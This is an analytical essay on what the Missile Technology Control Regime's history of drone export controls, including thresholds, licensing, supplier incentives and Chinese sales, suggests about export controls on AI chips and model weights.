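# What drone export controls teach about controlling AI chips and model weights

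## How export controls work and how to judge whether they last

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, found that American governments since 1945 have mostly used them to keep foreign buyers from acquiring something. At times they wanted only to keep their own firms out of a trade, such as the export of horses for slaughter, or to show disapproval of a foreign state. The controls on drones and AI are meant to deny buyers the goods, so they largely fail if buyers can buy them elsewhere, whereas a control meant only to keep a country's own firms out of a trade can still succeed.

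In 1987 seven governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement that restricts exports of missiles and large drones under the same rule. Over the almost forty years since, suppliers outside the agreement came to sell armed drones freely, and the United States loosened its own interpretation of the agreement. The AI controls are four years old. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips that China could use for AI in October 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that added trained AI models to a control list for the first time.

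### Licences, lists and thresholds

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for dual-use goods. To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter first checks a control list. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that the American list has nine categories and that each entry gives a classification number, a description of the item and the reason for controlling it. The exporter then checks whether that reason means a licence is required for the destination country. A product that isn't on the list can still need a licence if the buyer or the intended use is suspect, for example if the buyer works on weapons of mass destruction.

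List entries often use a technical threshold, a measurable figure that separates more sensitive items from less sensitive ones. For drones, the figures are range and payload. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km belongs to the MTCR's Category I, and one with the same range but a smaller payload belongs to Category II. The category determines the licensing policy, which is the standard officials use to judge an application. Officials may lean towards approval, weigh each application case by case, or presume refusal. They review applications for Category II drones case by case. For Category I, the MTCR guidelines prescribe a "strong presumption to deny", with rare exceptions.

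Even the strictest of these policies leaves room for a sale. The MTCR states that licences "are not bans", and its guidelines leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". In the United States, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any licence application submitted to the Department of Commerce. They have thirty days to recommend approval or denial, and a dispute between departments can go up through three levels of committee to the president. A government can therefore change which sales it allows without changing the control list, by giving the reviewing officials a new standard. This is a reinterpretation, a change in how one government applies an agreed rule while the wording stays the same.

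Export controls would be easy to evade if they covered only the first shipment out of the country. American law therefore also covers many re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?*, an American product remains subject to US rules after it leaves the country. A foreign product is also subject to them if controlled American components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is bound for a country that the United States designates as a supporter of terrorism. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology or in plants that depend on it. The United States can therefore restrict sales by foreign companies even when their governments have not agreed to the controls.

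### Acting alone and acting together

A control is unilateral when one government imposes it alone. Casey divides shared controls into plurilateral arrangements, in which a few states with closely related interests restrict membership to themselves, and multilateral regimes, which have public rules and let any state apply to join. CoCom was the Cold War committee through which NATO members, Japan and Australia coordinated controls on exports to communist countries. It was plurilateral by this definition, although its full name included the word "multilateral". Its members dissolved it in 1994.

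The four multilateral export control regimes are the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. None is based on a treaty. Members agree on lists by consensus, and each enforces them through its own law. The MTCR has 35 members and no way to check whether they comply, though they promise to consult one another before selling something that another member has refused to sell.

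The consensus rule makes an agreed list hard to loosen or extend. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2026 that Russia belongs to three of the four regimes and has been vetoing new entries. When a new entry is blocked, a government that wants the control must act alone or with a smaller group of countries. For years such groups were hard to assemble because allied governments insisted that their laws let them control little beyond the regime lists. Wolf and Weinstein described this obstacle in 2022 but thought it no longer applied. That year the United States and 37 other countries committed to similar controls on Russia and Belarus. Kevin Wolf had argued earlier, in a 2020 paper for the think tank CNAS, that a smaller group should include the countries able to make the item themselves.

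### The supplier's problem

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, can make a certain type of drone, and a buyer wants forty. A can deliver them in one year. B can deliver equally good drones in two years, and C can deliver worse ones in four. If nobody sells, the buyer needs ten years to develop its own.

| Who refuses to sell | When the buyer gets the drone | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Year 1, from A | None |
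| A | Year 2, from B | 1 year |
| A and B | Year 4, from C, at lower quality | 3 years |
| A, B and C | Year 10, from its own industry | 9 years |

By refusing, A loses the whole order and delays the buyer by one year. Casey adds that the buyer may have to pay more when there are fewer sellers, so a lone refusal is less effective but not useless. How much A achieves still depends mainly on what B and C do.

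The nine years in the last row are probably too generous, because the buyer reacts to the controls. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, modelled a country deciding whether to make an irreversible investment in its own arms production, and found that export controls can strengthen the incentive to invest. The investment may take a long time to produce results. Casey cites research on India's space programme that estimated it takes fifteen to twenty years of heavy spending to reach a basic capability. But a buyer that has built an industry can start exporting too. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop space industries that now compete worldwide, though some analysts dispute this.

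B and C may have reason to sell even though they too would be safer if the buyer didn't have the drone. *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) treats suppliers as governments that care about both profit and the security consequences of a sale. In an invented example, the order is worth 4 units of profit, split equally among the countries willing to sell, and the buyer's new drones reduce each of the three suppliers' security by 2 units, whoever sells them. If all three refuse, each ends at 0. If all three sell, each earns 4/3 and loses 2, ending at −2/3. A country that sells while the other two refuse ends at 4 − 2 = 2, while a country that refuses when another sells earns nothing and ends at −2. Each country is therefore better off selling whatever the others do, even though all three would be better off if they all refused than if they all sold.

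Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with the same weakness as a cartel. The members gain jointly from restricting supply, but each gains individually from cheating if it can avoid detection. Repetition can help sustain restraint. If countries face the same choice every year and one breach ends all restraint for good, a country that cheats in the example gains 2 once and loses 2/3 in every later year. Restraint is then worthwhile only if governments value each year at least three quarters as much as the year before. Smith and Udis list governments' patience among the factors that decide such games, along with the payoffs, the ability to monitor one another, the credibility of punishment, and the order in which countries move, including whether one of them leads. The payoffs depend on how threatened governments feel.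 Smith and Udis note that European governments cooperated best in CoCom when they saw the Soviet Union as a serious danger. In the example, once the security cost to each supplier exceeds 4, no country gains by being the first to sell.

A fourth country, D, might make the same drone and belong to no agreement. If D sells, the buyer gets its drones, and A, B and C suffer the security loss whether or not they sell. Refusing to sell then gains them nothing, except perhaps a little time.

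The drone's foreign availability is the degree to which a refused buyer can get an equivalent product from another country, here B, C or D. American law has a formal test for it, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* describes. The rival item must be of comparable quality, the country in question must actually be able to obtain it, the source must lie outside US jurisdiction, and the quantity must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. C's poorer drone might fail on quality, and B's would fail on quantity if B could build only two a year. B's drone also ordinarily does not qualify if B belongs to the same regime as A and sells only under licence.

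Under a procedure that covers only national security controls, an exporter who proves foreign availability may get the licence requirement removed or relaxed. The president can keep the control on national security grounds, but the Code of Federal Regulations then requires him to pursue negotiations with the governments of the source countries to eliminate the alternative supply. The drafters evidently saw that a country refusing to export can sensibly either persuade other suppliers to refuse too or reconsider its own refusal.

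### Chips and weights as things to control

An AI chip is a processor designed for the vast number of calculations involved in training and running AI models. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute. As with drones, officials can count chips, inspect them at a border and set a threshold for them. The American measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Smith and Udis thought arms control was easiest when there were few parties and the object was identifiable and had an unambiguous military purpose. Chips are identifiable, but a bank and an army can use the same kind. The parties are few, but according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold key chokepoints in the supply chain, which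 limits what the United States can do alone. Controls on chips also have a weakness that controls on drones lack, because a customer can rent time on a chip over a network (remote access) without any good crossing a border.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a working AI model, are stored in a file, so selling or stealing a copy leaves the owner with everything they had before. Export law covers such transfers in principle, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of an export includes any "transmission out of the United States". Enforcement is harder because a copy can leave without passing a customs officer, and nobody can be sure of recalling it. There are also other ways to get the capability besides buying the file. The theoretical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) allows for independent development, theft, leaks, distillation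 (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one), access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign developers. Actors that value the AI model more, or are better at getting round restrictions, obtain it sooner, so withholding may delay the most sophisticated adversaries least. Publishing the weights, which makes the system an open-weight model, is like giving drones away in unlimited numbers to anyone who asks. The time needed to obtain the weights then drops to roughly zero, though putting them to effective use may take longer.

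### Three tests of durability

Whether an export control has lasted depends on what one measures. The first test is whether the agreed text is still in force. The second is whether member governments still refuse the sales they agreed to refuse. The third is whether fewer buyers have the technology, or got it later, than they would have without the control.

Scholars of environmental agreements use much the same division. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, distinguishes the regulations a regime produces, the changes in its members' behaviour, and progress on the underlying problem. He warns that success on the first two does not guarantee the third. He cites a dataset of 37 cases in which half the regimes changed behaviour and 35 percent played a significant role in solving the problem.

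The third test compares the actual result with outcomes that nobody can observe. Young expresses it as a fraction, E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR), where AP is the actual result, NR is the result with no regime and CO is the best result that the parties could have reached together. In the drone example, measured by time of delivery, NR is year 1 and CO is year 10. If A alone refuses, the score is (2 − 1) / (10 − 1), or one ninth. If A and B both refuse, it is one third. This calculation is rarely possible in real cases. Young calls the fraction attractive in concept but hard to apply, and any claim that a control succeeded or failed depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

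The same control can pass one test and fail another. The MTCR's text still contains a presumption against exporting Category I drones, but American practice has changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began treating many of these drones as Category II in 2020, and in 2025 it adopted a review similar to the one for crewed fighter aircraft. As for spread, China, which is not an MTCR member, exports Category I drones, according to press and expert reports.

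Export controls in practice have become stricter than the list agreed at Wassenaar. Members have failed since 2022 to agree on several major additions to the list, but controls on quantum computers and semiconductors that they discussed there have since become national and EU law, as Bromley and Maletta point out. In the United States, BIS informally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued in January 2025 and covered chips and model weights. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that earlier regulations remained in force, including licence requirements for advanced chips bound for companies headquartered in China.

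Which of the causes that wore down restraint in the drone trade also apply to AI chips and model weights, and which do not? Given that, how long can governments expect the text of their shared controls to last, members to follow it, and the controls to limit the spread of AI?

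## 1987 to 1993: how drones came to be controlled as missiles

The MTCR began with American worries about ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early in flight and then coast to the target. In the late 1970s Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were all developing rockets, and the United States suspected that their nuclear programmes had military aims. Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997) found that all five depended on parts, know-how and machinery from a limited number of mostly industrialised countries, and that some of this help came through civilian projects. In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that a buyer could assemble American missile technology piece by piece under ordinary commercial licences.

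Export controls are an obvious tool when buyers depend on a few sellers. In November 1982, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 70, which ordered US agencies to restrain the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, control civilian rocket technology just as tightly, and work with the other supplier countries. The directive also covered cruise missiles, which are pilotless aircraft that fly under power all the way to the target. The 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime included drones because they share most of their technology with cruise missiles.

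### Seven governments and one list

The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy began talks on the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1983, according to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020). Canada and Japan joined later. Richard Speier, a Defense Department official who took part, wrote a first-hand history of the talks, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995). In its foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, describes the talks as "bottom up" policymaking by working-level experts with support from sub-cabinet officials.

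The hardest question in Bowen's account was how to treat space rockets. A rocket that launches satellites is almost the same machine as a ballistic missile, so the Americans wanted to control both. They took about 18 months to persuade all their partners, who by agreeing risked damaging legitimate space ventures and their relations with developing countries. In his account of the talks, Bowen mentions drones only as an entry on the control list.

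The negotiators left out the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, the regime's main focus. American officials said it was simpler to start with close allies and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because it earned money and influence from missile exports.

The seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987. Each adopted the same guidelines and control list, called the annex, as its own policy. According to the White House's *Statement by the Assistant to the President for Press Relations* (1987), the common list was meant to prevent "commercial advantage or disadvantage" for any of the seven. This addressed the supplier's problem, but only among the governments that had adopted the list.

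### Drones in, manned aircraft out

The first entry in the *Equipment and Technology Annex* (1987) covers complete rockets and "unmanned air vehicle systems", including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Most drones at the time were either targets, built for one-way flights to test missile accuracy, or very short-range surveillance craft (Horowitz, 2017). Governments feared that a buyer could put a nuclear weapon on a drone and use it as a cruise missile.

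This fear had a basis in engineering. Gormley and McMahon, writing in the mid-1990s, point out that engineers developed the first winged missiles from drones and scaled-down manned aircraft. If the list had covered cruise missiles but not drones, a buyer could have ordered a drone and converted it. *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Gormley and Speier, 2003) reports that Iraq had a programme in the 1980s to turn an Italian drone, the Mirach 600, into a land-attack cruise missile.

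Manned aircraft use much the same structures, engines, autopilots and navigation systems as drones. The *MTCR Handbook*, a 1998 guide to the control list, notes that any airplane with enough range and payload can serve as a drone once someone fits it with a guidance package or remote controls, but the guidelines exempt manned aircraft. Bowen reports that an American official gave two reasons for the exemption at the 1987 press conference. Missiles offered far more speed and surprise than manned aircraft, and governments had no feasible way to put comparable controls on an aircraft market that was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, also described combat aircraft as already widespread.

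The exemption also let companies export small jet engines, flight instruments and flight controls that were on the control list, if they were built into a manned aircraft or shipped in quantities suitable for spares. Gormley and McMahon call this a direct way to get around the restrictions on drones and cruise missiles.

Drones probably ended up on the missile side of the line because few exporters had much to lose from controls in 1987. Gormley and Speier write that modern drones were at best on the drawing board when governments negotiated the major security agreements. Aircraft makers did have a great deal to lose, and the official's argument for exempting aircraft would apply to large drones too if they ever became a big business. Speed and surprise don't explain the difference in treatment, because the handbook gives typical drones a speed of 360 to 540 km an hour, which is slow for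 a military aircraft.

### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

The negotiators chose 500 kg because they took it to be the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead. They chose 300 km because it matched the distances in the most compact regions where countries might use nuclear missiles. According to Bowen, they were thinking mainly of the Middle East. They based both figures on nuclear attack, not on surveillance or conventional bombing.

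A drone belongs to Category I only if it can meet both the range and payload figures on the same flight. A manufacturer might therefore advertise a drone with a small payload and a very long range, and claim that it falls outside Category I. But an aircraft can trade fuel for payload within the total weight it can lift, so the buyer could replace some of the fuel with a warhead.

The introduction to the 1987 annex did not require governments to take account of "the ability to trade off range and payload", but by 1993 the members had added a rule that did. Two hypothetical drones can illustrate the rule. Each flies 5 km per kilogram of fuel and leaves the factory with a 200 kg payload.

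| | Larger drone | Smaller drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel and payload it can lift together | 800 kg | 540 kg |
| As sold: payload, fuel, range | 200 kg, 600 kg, 3,000 km | 200 kg, 340 kg, 1,700 km |
| Refitted: payload, fuel, range | 500 kg, 300 kg, 1,500 km | 500 kg, 40 kg, 200 km |
| Category | I | II |

The larger drone is in Category I although its maker sells it with a payload far below 500 kg. The smaller one can't reach 300 km with 500 kg on board, so it stays in Category II. A drone with this fuel consumption crosses the line when it can lift 560 kg, made up of 500 kg of payload and 60 kg of fuel for 300 km. (Real drones burn more fuel when they are heavier, and the airframe needs the room and strength for the larger payload.)

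The United States and China disagreed over this kind of calculation for the M-11, a Chinese ballistic missile with a stated range of 280 km. American officials argued that with a lighter warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry more than 500 kg. China's leaders rejected the claim that the missile exceeded the limits. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, the handbook's chapter on smaller systems, warns that a system's real capability may differ a good deal from its maker's specification, and that working it out may be more complex for a drone than for a ballistic missile. The members did not adopt definitions of range and payload until 2002, and Gormley and Speier note that they weakened those definitions by letting the exporting government alone determine range.

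Range here is the distance a drone can fly in one direction. The law firm Wiggin and Dana, explaining the same concept in US arms export rules, describes it as how far a drone can go on full tanks in perfect conditions, even if it then crashes. This is the right measure for a nuclear attack, since the attacker doesn't need the drone back. An operator who does need it back can send a drone with a 300 km range at most 150 km from base.

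### How a government was to judge a sale

Besides complete rockets and drones, Category I covers major subsystems, such as rocket engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make any of these. A larger system that contains a Category I part normally belongs to Category I too. The guidelines prohibit exports of the factories "until further notice", which is the only absolute ban in the rules. The reason, according to Gormley and Speier, is that a regime against proliferation shouldn't create new suppliers.

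The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) sets two conditions for the rare export of a complete Category I drone. The buyer's government must give binding undertakings, and the exporting government must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the drone only for the stated purpose, so it would share the blame if the buyer misused it.

Officials then weigh a set of factors, which apply to everything on the list. There were five in 1987, and the MTCR guidelines now have six:

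1. concerns about the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear weapons only, in the 1987 version);
2. the capabilities and aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes;
3. how much the export could help to develop delivery systems for such weapons, other than manned aircraft;
4. the likely end use, including the value of the buyer's assurances;
5. relevant multilateral agreements;
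6. the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item (the later addition).

The guidelines don't list foreign availability as a factor, so they give a government no stated reason to approve a drone sale merely because another supplier would sell the drone instead.

If exporting any item on the list, including a Category II item, could contribute to a delivery system for these weapons, the buyer's government must also give assurances before the export can go ahead. It must promise to use the item only for the stated purpose, and to get the exporting government's consent before modifying or copying it, or passing on the item, a copy of it or anything derived from it. The guidelines don't provide for inspections to check that it keeps these promises.

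### The revision of 1993

Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at American and allied forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and governments were increasingly worried about chemical and biological weapons. In January 1993 the regime's members extended it to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

The old payload threshold made little sense for the new purpose. A nuclear weapon has a minimum weight because it needs a critical mass of nuclear material, the least that will sustain a chain reaction, but even a small load of a biological agent can be dangerous. The members added a new entry, Item 19, which kept the 300 km range threshold but dropped the payload requirement. It placed all other complete rockets and drones with that range in Category II. In 1987 Category II had contained only parts, materials and equipment, so a complete drone that could carry 300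 kg for 2,000 km had not been on the list.

Several members had been selling drones in that gap. The United States sold Egypt the Scarab, a reconnaissance drone with a range of 2,250 km, and Italy sold a 900 km version of its Mirach to Iraq, Libya and Argentina. Gormley and McMahon observe that these exports escaped the strictest controls because they fell short of the Category I threshold. They also found that members were much more willing to sell cruise missiles and drones than ballistic missiles. Britain and Italy, for example, had sold no ballistic missiles to developing countries. The consensus on restraint was weaker for drones than for ballistic missiles well before anyone sold an armed drone.

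The revision also changed the role of the buyer's purpose. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) extends the strong presumption of denial to any missile, on the list or not, that a government judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Bowen concludes that the regime's focus became the buyer's intention, whatever the missile's range and payload. That is true of small systems, but for Category I items the new text requires particular restraint "regardless of their purpose", a phrase absent from the 1987 version. After 1993, evidence of a dangerous purpose could bring a small drone under the presumption of denial. A large drone was under it even if the buyer wanted it only for border patrols, and a government could approve the sale only as a rare exception.

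### No inspectors and no penalties

The regime's first serious test was the Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a projected range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina said it was for launching satellites. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European companies were supplying the project, although several of their governments had just joined the MTCR. Companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not joined, were helping too. By July 1988 American intelligence had concluded that the project's ultimate goal was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

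Some analysts blamed the lack of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to ensure that members interpreted and enforced the rules the same way. Bowen considers such an agency unrealistic for a voluntary arrangement that governments had negotiated in secret. Instead, the members began meeting regularly and set up a permanent contact point in Paris. When they compared their national control lists, they found that they were not consistently controlling the same items. Their procedures also differed. In 1989 Britain gave its exporters a general licence for dual-use Category II goods going to other members, which removed case-by-case review.

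The early controls had some success. Argentina announced the end of the Condor II in 1990, and Bowen attributes this largely to the members' embargo and American pressure. He judged that by January 1993 North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete ballistic missiles in breach of the guidelines.

The MTCR has no penalties. In November 1990 the US Congress added some by requiring sanctions on American and foreign companies that took part in trade the regime prohibited. The Bush administration opposed the law because it wanted to balance missile policy against other national interests. Under the law, the president could not impose sanctions if another member government had authorised the export, unless there had been fraud or misrepresentation. The law could therefore punish companies that evaded their government's controls, and companies in countries outside the regime,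 but it gave the United States no leverage over a member government that chose to approve a sale.

The 1993 revision needed consensus, as do all the regime's own decisions, according to the MTCR (2017) handbook. When it passed, the members were relatively like-minded liberal democracies, according to Bowen. The regime still required consensus after it admitted members that had less in common.

### Who joined and who only promised

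The regime had 22 members by January 1993. The newcomers were the rest of the European Community, along with Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland. The United States had pressed for the Europeans to join because the Community planned to remove its internal trade barriers at the end of 1992. After that, a company could have moved controlled goods to a neighbouring country outside the MTCR and exported them from there.

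In September 1993 the Clinton administration relaxed its conditions for new members. A country that gave up its offensive missiles could keep its civilian rockets and became eligible to buy space technology from other members. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all former targets of the controls, had joined by 1998. India followed in 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

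Other governments promised to follow the guidelines without becoming members. Any government can do this by declaring that it will apply them. These adherents take no part in the members' decisions, so they cannot propose or block changes to the list. What they receive in return depends on the deal each negotiates, usually with the United States.

Israel adhered after the United States threatened to sanction Israeli companies that had transferred missile technology to South Africa and to cut defence business with others. The threat was hard to ignore because Israel relied on American support for its military edge over its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union adhered in June 1990. Within five months it had agreed to sell India's space programme rocket engines and the technology to produce them. It considered the sale consistent with its promise, but the United States considered it a clear violation.

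China put its promise in writing in 1992, and the United States in turn lifted sanctions it had imposed over the transfer of M-11 technology to Pakistan. Bowen writes that China's actions repeatedly failed to match its words, partly because the state's arms exporters had little fear of punishment. American officials were never sure what China thought it had agreed to.

These promises were important for controlling drones. The *MTCR Handbook*, published in 1998, lists five countries whose companies made Category I drones or cruise missiles: Australia, China, Israel, Russia and the United States. Russia had joined the regime by then, but China and Israel had not, and the members had no common procedure for making them keep their promises.

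### What a drone could do and what people did with it

In 1987, drones' capabilities were a reasonable basis for treating them as missiles. Any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km can carry a simple nuclear warhead that far, whatever its owner bought it for. Winged craft are also well suited to spreading biological agents, because they can release the agents steadily along a line. Gormley and Speier cite simulations in which the lethal area of a biological attack was at least ten times as large with a cruise missile as with a ballistic missile. Officials would gain little by relying on a buyer's stated purpose, since the buyer could change its mind after delivery.

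In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, and they measured a cruise missile's range up to its "point of impact". Gormley and Speier argue that an armed drone may fall outside that definition because it lands and flies again. The MTCR annex does not distinguish reusable drones from missiles that fly once, and it classifies every drone by the heaviest load it could deliver on a one-way trip. Its drafters can hardly have overlooked the difference, because they named reconnaissance drones, which are of little use unless their operators get them or their pictures back.

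Horowitz objects that a modern drone's capabilities don't change meaningfully at the thresholds. A drone with a 450 kg payload is about as useful for surveillance or air strikes as one with a 500 kg payload, and its value depends much more on whether the owner can process the information it collects. He accepts that someone could still fly a drone carrying a weapon of mass destruction into a target, but notes that the same is true of manned aircraft. Gormley and Speier saw the same change in how drones were used, but wanted to keep the Category I rule because large drones could still deliver nuclear weapons, and because an exception for drones would invite demands for another one for space rockets.

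Both positions are coherent, but they differ on how much weight to give a rare but catastrophic use compared with the ordinary one. In 1987 governments could avoid the question because there was little ordinary demand for large drones. Demand grew after 2001, when the United States began using armed drones in Afghanistan.

The MTCR set no date for its members to reconsider the classification, and a single objection was enough to keep large drones in the same category as ballistic missiles. By contrast, as of 2003, the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on dual-use drones were due to expire in December 2004 unless every member agreed to renew them, so any member could end them by objecting.

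## 2001 to 2017: armed drones and suppliers outside the agreement

The American company General Atomics developed the Predator, a scout drone that was at first unarmed. The US Air Force first deployed a squadron of them to Bosnia in 1995, according to CNAS's 2017 policy report *Drone Proliferation*. A Predator could stay in the air for 24 hours. The squadron found targets for fighter jets, tracked refugees and checked bomb damage. Congress more than doubled the Predator budget for the following year, from $50 million to $115.8 million.

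In October 2000 the United States began flying Predators over Afghanistan in search of Osama bin Laden. An unarmed drone might find him, but he could be gone before a missile arrived from elsewhere. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, therefore pushed to put missiles on the Predator. In early 2001 the United States tested it with Hellfire missiles, which weigh about 50 kg each. The first armed strike followed in November, two months after the September 11 attacks.

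CNAS cites estimates that President George W. Bush ordered 50 drone strikes against terrorists and that President Obama had ordered 506 by early 2016. Militaries also used armed drones in ordinary campaigns. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones such as the Predator, dates the first British strike to May 2008, during the war in Afghanistan. British crews later flew the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

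The two American drones fall on opposite sides of the Category I line. By the US Air Force's figures, the Reaper carries about 1,700 kg and has a range of about 1,850 km, so it is well inside Category I. The Predator carries about 200 kg and has a range of about 1,240 km. Carrying less fuel to make room for more payload would not move it into Category I. It weighs 512 kg empty and can take off at no more than 1,020 kg, which leaves 508 kg for fuel and payload. A 500 kg payload would leave 8 kg for fuel, far too little to fly 300 km.

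### American sales to allies

Britain began flying Reapers in 2007. By September 2015 the United States had also sold Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and NATO, according to the Stimson Center's *UAV Export Controls and Regulatory Challenges* (2015). The United States had also approved sales to Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and a lease to Switzerland. The strong presumption of denial evidently allowed exceptions for close allies.

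The United States supplied armed drones to only a few countries. Congress ordered a study of the MTCR's effect on large drones from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which delivered *Assessment of the proliferation of certain remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Nacouzi, Williams and colleagues, 2018) in June 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*, the study counted 103 large drones that Washington had approved for sale and found that only Italy, Spain and Britain had received armed versions. The Stimson Center listed five buyers of "armed (or armable)" drones in 2017: those three, France and the Netherlands.

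The lists differ partly because several allies bought Reapers without weapons and armed them years later. France armed its Reapers in late 2019. Spain agreed to buy missiles for its Reapers in 2023, and the Dutch defence ministry confirmed only in August 2026 that its Reapers were flying with weapons. Going by Drone Wars UK's dates, Britain was for more than a decade the only country besides the United States with armed Reapers in service.

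Italy waited longest for an answer. CNAS found that the State Department took four years to approve Italy's request to arm its Reapers. Approval came in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition in Italy delayed the project, and the armed drones entered service only in late 2023. Horowitz complained in 2017 that the United States could sell a NATO ally an F-35 fighter more easily than an unarmed Reaper.

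### The refused buyers

Critics of American policy cite the case of Jordan most often. In spring 2014 General Atomics applied for licences to market the Predator XP, an unarmed export version of the Predator, to Jordan and many other countries. The US government formally refused the Jordanian application on 28 October, according to UAS Vision's *No Predators for Jordan*, which cites the office of Californian congressman Duncan Hunter. Jordan already had American F-16s, received more than $300 million a year in American military aid, and was fighting Islamic State alongside the United States.

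The official explanation doesn't fit the drone that Jordan wanted. The Washington Times (2015) quotes a letter to Hunter of 11 August 2015, in which the State Department cited an international commitment to presume denial for drones with "the range and payload" of a Predator or a Reaper. That was correct for the Reaper, but CNAS places the Predator XP below the Category I limit, and the original Predator's weights suggest the same. The department also called the drones "these particular armed platforms", although Hunter had pressed for unarmed ones. The MTCR would have let the United States judge this sale case by case, so the refusal came from American caution or from a reading of the rule stricter than its text.

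The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered the Predator XP in 2013. The United States refused to supply armed versions, as AIN's *STOL Predator/Sky Guardian Variant Attracts Emirati Interest* (2023) recounts, and the UAE bought armed Wing Loong drones from China. Drone Wars UK dates the first Wing Loongs to 2015 and dates confirmed sightings of the larger Wing Loong II to October 2017. AIN calls the Wing Loong IIs "less than satisfactory". They had to fly alongside the unarmed American drones, which had far better sensors.

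By 2016, Jordan had six Chinese CH-4B drones, which can carry weapons. It was reportedly unhappy with them, put them up for sale and may since have withdrawn them from service.

Breaking Defense (2018) lists Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and the UAE as countries that asked for American drones without success. Saudi Arabia ordered two CH-4s and up to five Wing Loongs in 2014, and Egypt had Wing Loongs by 2016. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, identifies the Saudi Wing Loongs as Wing Loong IIs in its country study *Saudi Arabia*. They were probably the older Wing Loong I, because Drone Wars UK reports that Nigeria became the third operator of the Wing Loong II in 2020, after China and the UAE.

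RUSI's *Saudi Arabia* attributes the Saudi purchase mainly to prestige and plans for a domestic arms industry. The air force already had hundreds of modern jets, and its Chinese drones could not exchange data with them or with its Western command systems. The refusal may therefore have had little effect on what the Saudi air force could do.

Iraq is a less clear case of refusal. It bought at least four CH-4s in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for Predators, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. The Iraqi air force said the CH-4s had carried out more than 260 strikes on Islamic State by the second half of 2018. A year later, a US military report suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left only one working.

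### China, Israel and Turkey as suppliers

By 2017 China had sold armed drones to ten countries: Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and the UAE. CNAS found that China had made every international transfer of armed drones up to then, except the American sale to Britain.

Chinese drones were cheaper than American ones. A CH-5, which is newer and larger than the CH-4, cost about $8 million by one estimate, less than half the price of a Reaper (Washington Times, 2018), though the price of either depends on the ground stations and other equipment included. Chinese sales also came with fewer conditions. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said that China did not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies" (Majalla, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*). Buyers of American drones had to accept limits on use, and at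 one point even France needed Washington's permission to deploy armed Reapers.

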